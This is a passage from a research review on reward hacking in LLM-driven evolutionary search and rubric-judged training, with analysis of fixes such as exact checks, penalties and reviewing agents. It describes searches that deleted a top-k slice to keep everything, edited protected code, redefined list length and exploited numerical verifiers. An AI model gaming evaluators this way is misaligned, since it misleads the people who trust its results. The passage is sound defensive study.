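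A list of narrow questions can also leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three judges from different model families to check training based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria. Stronger judges reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Even the stronger judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a study with this design, the judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts.

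Restricting what the judge reads can help too. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and uses a model to label the skills each one requires. The labels determine where a puzzle goes in a MAP-Elites archive. In one experiment, the generator added comments that claimed skills the code didn't need, and the labelling model copied those claims. The archive looked varied but contained mostly simple, unrelated programs. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. The anecdote includes no measurement of the improvement. A user who wants a judge to grade code for simplicity could also remove the comments, but the grades would then ignore whether the comments are useful.

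**Several judges** help less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, averaging n judges reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between judges (ρ) is 0.44, nine judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about two effective votes. In that study, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method from another study beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two known exploits. Neither study tested its methods during reinforcement learning.

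**Changing the judge** can help a lot, but a larger model isn't always better. On Gozel's interval task, only 4 of 96 programs fooled Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, compared with 90 and 93 for Opus. When Gozel asked both models to solve the task themselves, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one of three. Asking a judge to solve the task and checking its answers with hidden tests costs only pennies and can be done before a search.

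Gozel also had the judge write its own solution first and then compare candidates with it. With Opus, the number of bad programs that scored well on the interval task fell to zero in both runs. On the duration task, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. In one of those runs, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution, but the evaluator scored them at 0.99.

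Developers can also retrain a judge on exploits they have found. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false approvals during training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found exploits that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

**A trusted check during training** limits the damage if it runs often enough. In another experiment in the same review, running the check at every tenth step made an otherwise lasting stall in learning temporary. Preventing a complete collapse required a check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that triggered false approvals.

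## Why do exact checks accept bad candidates, and can a reviewing model catch them?

An exact check accepts a bad candidate when the property it tests leaves out something the user wants. The omission can be as simple as failing to count the items in a list. A reviewing model, which reads a program or an evaluator and looks for exploits, can detect omissions that no test covers. So far there is little evidence that such reviews improve a search.

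### A compression rule that kept everything

Poudel and colleagues used a system called CacheCraft to evolve the compression rules described earlier, including one that kept a language model's entire stored record. This happened in two of four runs that began with the same program. The best rule in each of those two runs was supposed to discard 88% of the record, yet it scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, close to the model's 95.7 with no compression. The similarity made the researchers suspicious, so they inspected which positions the two rules kept.

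A rule scores each position in the text and keeps the k positions with the highest scores. The original code used a standard function, `argpartition`, to reorder the positions so that the best k came last, then took those k with `[-k:]`. For example, if positions 0 to 4 have scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and k is 2, `argpartition` might produce the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, and `[-k:]` would keep 1 and 3. In both runs, an edit deleted `[-k:]`, so the rule returned every position.

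The benchmark score was accurate, because a model does perform that well with its whole record. But the benchmark measures only the quality of the answers, and the evaluator did not check whether the rule respected the size limit. At 88% compression, the limit for a text of 4,096 tokens is 491 tokens, so comparing the number of tokens kept with that limit would have exposed both rules.

When the researchers restored the missing characters, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. An established method called ChunkKV scored 69.2, and the researchers' own best rule, from another run, scored 84.6. The score of 27.0 suggests that the flaw also hindered the search. Once a rule keeps everything, its formula for scoring positions no longer affects the result, so the search can't distinguish a good formula from a useless one. Any later rounds spent on the formula were probably wasted.

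The researchers then required an exact number of positions, but loosened this for rules that keep whole chunks of text, which can't always hit an exact number of tokens. These rules must keep at least one position, with no repeats and none outside the text, and must keep the same number for every text in a batch. A rule that keeps everything can pass. The code that selects chunks normally limits how many are kept, but an edit to that code could remove the limit. Adding an upper limit to the check would catch this. For example, with chunks of 20 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens has 205 chunks, and a rule that discards 88% may keep 24 of them, or at most 480 tokens.

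### An edit to code that should have stayed fixed

In later runs, the researchers allowed edits only to the scoring formula. Markers in the program showed where the editable part began and ended, and the code that selects the top k positions was outside them.

One of these runs completed 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, its best program used the same three signals as the researchers' own best rule and scored 90.5 on the small sample and 90.7 on the larger one. At iteration 1,264, a new best program scored 96.1 and 95.6, about the same as with no compression. An edit had removed `[-k:]` again, this time from the protected code. Under CacheCraft's fitness formula, the faulty program scored 95.7 and the genuine one 90.7, so the search replaced the genuine program with the faulty one. Poudel and colleagues report the program from iteration 1,073 as the run's result.

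The markers had no effect because OpenEvolve, the software that ran the search, did not enforce them. Its default prompt did not mention them, and the code that applies edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the same run, an edit had removed 17 of the 22 fields in a protected data structure.

The researchers propose three repairs:

- reject any edit outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code;
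- add a sentence to the prompt that explains the markers;
- check every program's output for the wrong length or for a selection that covers the whole text.

The first repair is much stronger than the second, because a language model can ignore a sentence in a prompt. The third is still necessary, because the first two incidents occurred in code that the search was allowed to edit. It would also catch a chunk rule that keeps everything. The researchers included the first and third repairs in a draft template for future searches.

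### A list with a false length

AlphaEvolve doesn't let the search edit the evaluation function, but a program can still change what a protected evaluator measures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that AlphaEvolve had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for that list.

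This is possible because Python gets an object's length by running a method that belongs to the object, and the program that created the object can define that method. An evaluator can therefore get a length of 1,000 for a list of three items.

The same trick could defeat CacheCraft's repaired check, which compares the length of the returned list with the limit. A program could return all 4,096 positions in a list whose length method returns 491. To prevent this, the evaluator can copy the items into an ordinary list, count the copy, and use only the copy in the benchmark. If the benchmark ran on the original object, it could still use all 4,096 positions.

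Another participant said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The study describes reward hacking as a frequent failure, but it doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments were affected.

### Approximations in mathematical verifiers

AlphaEvolve also exploited verifiers that test a continuous object at a finite number of points. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that this score can't exceed 0.411.

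The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the integration method.

For a simpler example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under sin²(10πx) between 0 and 1 by averaging its values at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The function is zero at all ten points, so the estimate is zero, but the true area is one half. If a score divides by the square of the area, underestimating the area by half makes the score four times too high. A finer grid doesn't remove the flaw, because a function that oscillates faster can be zero at all the new points too.

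Georgiev and colleagues write that, if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integrals then become finite sums. The overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step width, so an evaluator can find the exact minimum by checking only those shifts, provided the range of shifts also ends at such a multiple. The same restriction worked well on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds. It limits which functions the search can propose, but not necessarily severely, since one of those results used a function with 50,000 steps.

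In another problem, the score depended on the last point where a function changes sign, and an earlier point was better. The researchers compared two verifiers for this problem. One used ordinary floating-point numbers, which made it fast but "leaky". The other was slower and used rational arithmetic, which stores numbers as exact fractions.

Rounding can hide a polynomial's sign changes, as it does for x² − 2x + (1 − 10⁻²⁰). Floating-point numbers usually have about 16 significant digits, so a computer rounds the last term to 1. The polynomial then becomes (x − 1)², which is never negative. The exact polynomial equals −10⁻²⁰ at x = 1 and changes sign on either side of 1. A floating-point verifier would miss both changes and could give the function a better score than it should. For a related bound on sphere packing, Georgiev and colleagues had to use extended precision and rational arithmetic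 to define the verifier.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help when the evaluator tests too few cases. In one set of experiments, AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The researchers wanted constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers p, but a program can test only finitely many. They scored each construction on many large primes and then asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to prove a formula for its size.

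In three dimensions, one construction has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points when p is one more than a multiple of four. For p = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The researchers compared Deep Think's formulas with the sizes they had computed for several primes. In one case, they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to turn the argument into a formal proof in Lean, which covers every prime in the theorem. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

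The rational arithmetic and the Lean proof both address the kinds of gap that an exploit could use, but Georgiev and colleagues don't describe either as a response to a particular exploit. They directly connect only one repair, the restriction to step functions, to cheating in the overlap problem, and they didn't rerun that problem to test the restriction.

### Soft penalties for hard constraints

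Once someone identifies a missing requirement, the user has to decide how to score candidates that violate it. Google Cloud recommends soft penalties, even for hard constraints. These penalties shrink as a program gets closer to meeting the constraint, so they can guide the search toward it in a way that a strict gate can't.

An example from mathematics supports this reasoning. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous score based on distances. The search was faster and more successful than with a score that counted the touching cylinders and gave every illegal arrangement minus infinity.

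But a soft penalty can be too small. Suppose CacheCraft had subtracted λ points for each percentage point of the record that a rule kept beyond the permitted 12%. The score would be:

S − λv

Here S is the benchmark score and v is the excess in percentage points. The table applies this formula to the researchers' best rule, the rule that kept everything, and an invented rule that keeps 13%.

| Rule | Share kept | Benchmark score | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
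|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best valid rule | at most 12% | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Invented rule | 13% | 86.0 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| Rule that keeps everything | 100% | 95.6 | 86.8 | 7.6 | −784.4 |

With λ = 0.1, the rule that keeps everything still ranks first. Its benchmark score is 11 points higher than the valid rule's and its excess is 88 percentage points, so it falls behind the valid rule only when λ is above 11/88 = 0.125. With λ = 1, it drops to last place, but the invented rule ranks first because it gains 1.4 points from an excess of only one percentage point. With λ = 10, the valid rule ranks first.

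A penalty that prevents a large violation can still be too small to prevent a small one that brings a disproportionate gain. To prevent every violation, the penalty weight λ has to exceed the greatest possible gain per unit of violation, which the user usually doesn't know in advance.

Google Cloud also suggests −10,000 or −100,000 as an effective penalty against reward hacking. Subtracting a flat 10,000 from both invalid rules would put them far below the valid one. But the rule that keeps everything would score −9,904.4 and the invented rule −9,914.0, so the worse violation would rank higher. This ranking would reward the search for moving away from the limit.

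A fixed penalty and a gradual one work better together. If every invalid rule loses 100 points plus one point for each percentage point of excess, the invented rule scores −15.0 and the rule that keeps everything scores −92.4. Benchmark scores run from 0 to 100, so no invalid rule can outrank a valid one, but an invalid rule still scores higher as it gets closer to the limit. Invalid rules can still become parents, so the user should choose the winner only from valid rules.

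Even a well-chosen penalty can steer a search towards candidates that don't lead to a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* quotes a conversation about slicing a set of edges with as few hyperplanes as possible. The AlphaEvolve team thought the search was failing because the reward gave it too little direction. The user suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge. This would rank complete solutions first, but an arrangement that slices 99% of the edges still might not be a useful step towards one that slices them all.

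A penalty can't affect a violation that the evaluator doesn't measure. CacheCraft's original evaluator didn't count the positions, so it would have had no excess to penalise at any value of λ.

### Reviewing the evaluator before a search

The AlphaEvolve team tried to find such omissions before they could affect a search. Its interface includes a critique agent, a language model that examines an experiment's setup when the user tests it. The model's prompt lists common patterns that led to reward hacking in earlier experiments. The user can then correct the evaluator before starting a search that may take days.

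The critique agent doesn't grade candidates or contribute to their scores, so evolution doesn't favour programs that fool it. A false alarm takes some of the user's time but doesn't eliminate a good candidate. The agent's main weakness is that it examines the setup before the search has produced any programs. It may recognise an evaluator that never checks the type of a returned object, but it may miss a new exploit unlike anything in its prompt.

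*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls the agent a "valuable safety net" and reports that it was effective at identifying common reward hacks. Users found that it helped them discover flaws more quickly, but hacks still commonly emerged during searches. The study acknowledges that evidence that its AI-based support tools are effective is limited. It had no comparison group without the agent and doesn't report how many flaws the agent found or missed.

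A direct test would give the agent a mix of old evaluators with known flaws, such as CacheCraft's before the repair, and corrected versions. It would measure the share of flawed evaluators that the agent identifies and the share of corrected ones that it wrongly flags. The test should include flaws that aren't already in the agent's prompt.

### Reviewing every program in Vesper

A reviewer can also inspect candidates during the search. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built such a reviewer into Vesper, the evolutionary search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Vesper uses coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the reviewer flags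 a program, Vesper doesn't use it as a parent.

The researchers tested Vesper on the circle-packing task described earlier, where the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. They used two generators, gpt-5.2-codex and a smaller, less expensive model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The smaller model was the reviewer in both cases. They also varied whether the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. They ran each condition twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per search.

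The table shows the numbers of programs and flags averaged over the two runs, and the best score from either run.

| Generator | Past attempts available | Review | Programs | Flagged | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
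| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without review, the stronger generator produced programs that scored above 10¹⁰, whether or not it could consult past attempts. For searches without review, the table shows the best scores left after the researchers discarded every result above 3.

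That limit can't discard a valid packing. If the radii are r₁ to r₂₆, the total area of the circles is π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²), which can't exceed the area of the square, 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is greatest when all the circles are the same size. Therefore:

r₁ + … + r₂₆ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

A score of 10¹⁰ is thus impossible, and a single comparison is enough to reject it.

### Did the reviews improve the search?

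Ishibashi and colleagues' table of best scores doesn't support their conclusion that review improved the stronger generator's results. They cite the condition without access to past attempts, where the best score was 2.63599 both with and without review. With access to past attempts, the best score was lower with review.

The text and the table also differ slightly on how many programs the reviewer flagged in that condition. The text gives 29 of 352 programs, or 8.2%, while the table gives averages of 26 flags and 338 programs, and a rate of 7.8%. The text may describe one of the two runs.

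Review could still have helped in ways the best score doesn't show. Three of the four conditions with the stronger generator reached exactly 2.63599, so the search may have been close to the best possible packing. Taking the better of two runs could also hide a run that an exploit had ruined. A better measure would be the average number of tokens needed to reach a given score over many runs.

The searches without review did better than one might expect, since in both conditions at least one run found a packing that scored 2.63599. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless. Vesper keeps at most five programs on each island and selects a parent from the top 20% of scores 70% of the time. If it applies this rule within an island, the top 20% is one program, so a program with a score of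 10¹⁰ would be the parent in 70% of rounds. The successful runs might have found the packing before the exploits appeared, or on an island the exploits hadn't reached.

Results from the weaker generator give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. The reviewer flagged none of its programs, so review couldn't have changed which ones became parents. Yet the best scores were lower with review, by about 0.009 in one comparison and 0.024 in the other. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to review leaving fewer tokens for new programs. But the reviewed searches produced only 3% and 8% fewer programs, and the score dropped more in the comparison where the number of programs dropped less. Chance probably explains much of the difference. If so, the fall from 2.63599 to 2.63110 with the stronger generator isn't good evidence that review did harm.

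The drawback of review is clearer with the stronger generator, where searches with review produced about a quarter fewer programs. Across all four comparisons, searches with review used roughly 14,000 to 31,000 more tokens per program than those without it. The same paper reports that OpenEvolve, which generates each program with a single model call, used 24,000 to 27,000 tokens per program in total.

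### Do stronger models produce more exploits?

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The evidence for a difference between the two generators is fairly strong, because it doesn't depend only on the reviewer. Without review, the weaker generator's highest score was 2.63598, so none of its programs reported an impossible score, as the stronger generator's did.

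But two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the rate of exploits depended on more than the model. With the stronger model, gpt-5.2-codex, the reviewer flagged about twice the share of programs when agents could consult past attempts. In OpenEvolve, the same model produced about 1,510 programs per run, and none scored above 2.55. It returned code from a single call there, whereas in Vesper it was an agent with unrestricted access to a workspace containing both the program and the evaluation code. The stronger model may therefore produce gross exploits mainly when it can inspect or change the evaluator.

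Poudel and colleagues advise using a stronger model to generate edits because they expect it to respect unenforced limits more often. They didn't test this, and Vesper's results give reason to doubt it. Keeping the evaluator outside the agent's workspace would be safer than relying on either model to leave it alone.

The reviewer's accuracy is also unknown. Ishibashi and colleagues report how many programs it flagged, but not how many flags were correct or how many exploits it missed. If it caught every exploit among the 338 programs but also flagged 5% of the legitimate ones, about 16 of its 26 flags would be mistakes. A person can read 26 programs in a reasonable time, so the researchers could check every flag and a random sample of the programs that passed.

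The zero rate for the weaker generator is especially uncertain because the same model was also the reviewer, and it may not recognise the subtler mistakes it tends to make. No scores were impossible, which rules out gross exploits, but a program could still gain a tiny amount by letting circles overlap slightly.

### What a reviewer adds to a bound

A limit on the score catches only impossibly high results. The CacheCraft rules that kept everything scored 95.6, just below the 95.7 scored without compression, so a limit at the uncompressed score would have accepted them. A reviewer that compared each program with its parent could have noticed that the edit removed `[-k:]`. It could also notice a list that defines its own length method, or an edit to the evaluator, even if the score looked ordinary.

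Circle packing is a poor test of a reviewing model's advantage because an exact check can cover the whole task. A separate program can read the 26 centres and radii, confirm that all the radii are positive, check the 325 pairs of circles for overlap, check that each circle stays within the four sides, and calculate the sum of the radii itself. If the candidate can't alter that program, a model doesn't need to judge whether the packing is valid. A reviewing model is more useful when part of the goal has no exact test.

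Unlike a valid bound, a reviewer may also reject an unusual but legitimate method, which the search then can't use as a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues include hard-coded outputs among their examples of exploits. In a sorting task, a program that contains only the expected answers is useless. But in circle packing, a program that prints the coordinates of a better packing gives the user what they want, however the coordinates were found. The reviewer's instructions therefore need to specify whether the goal is the algorithm or the object it produces.

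A reviewer can also miss an exploit. If its verdict decides which programs become parents, evolution can favour programs that the reviewer wrongly clears, as happened with the model judges described earlier. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable calls to inexpensive language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited in their evaluators. Vesper's reviewer is also an inexpensive model, although Vesper's published results don't show that the search learned to fool it.

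A user can reduce both kinds of error by inspecting each flagged program. If the user finds a real exploit, they can write an exact test for the missing requirement and run it on the whole archive. For CacheCraft, that test counts the positions kept. If the flag was wrong, the program can return to the archive, although the search will have run for some rounds without it.
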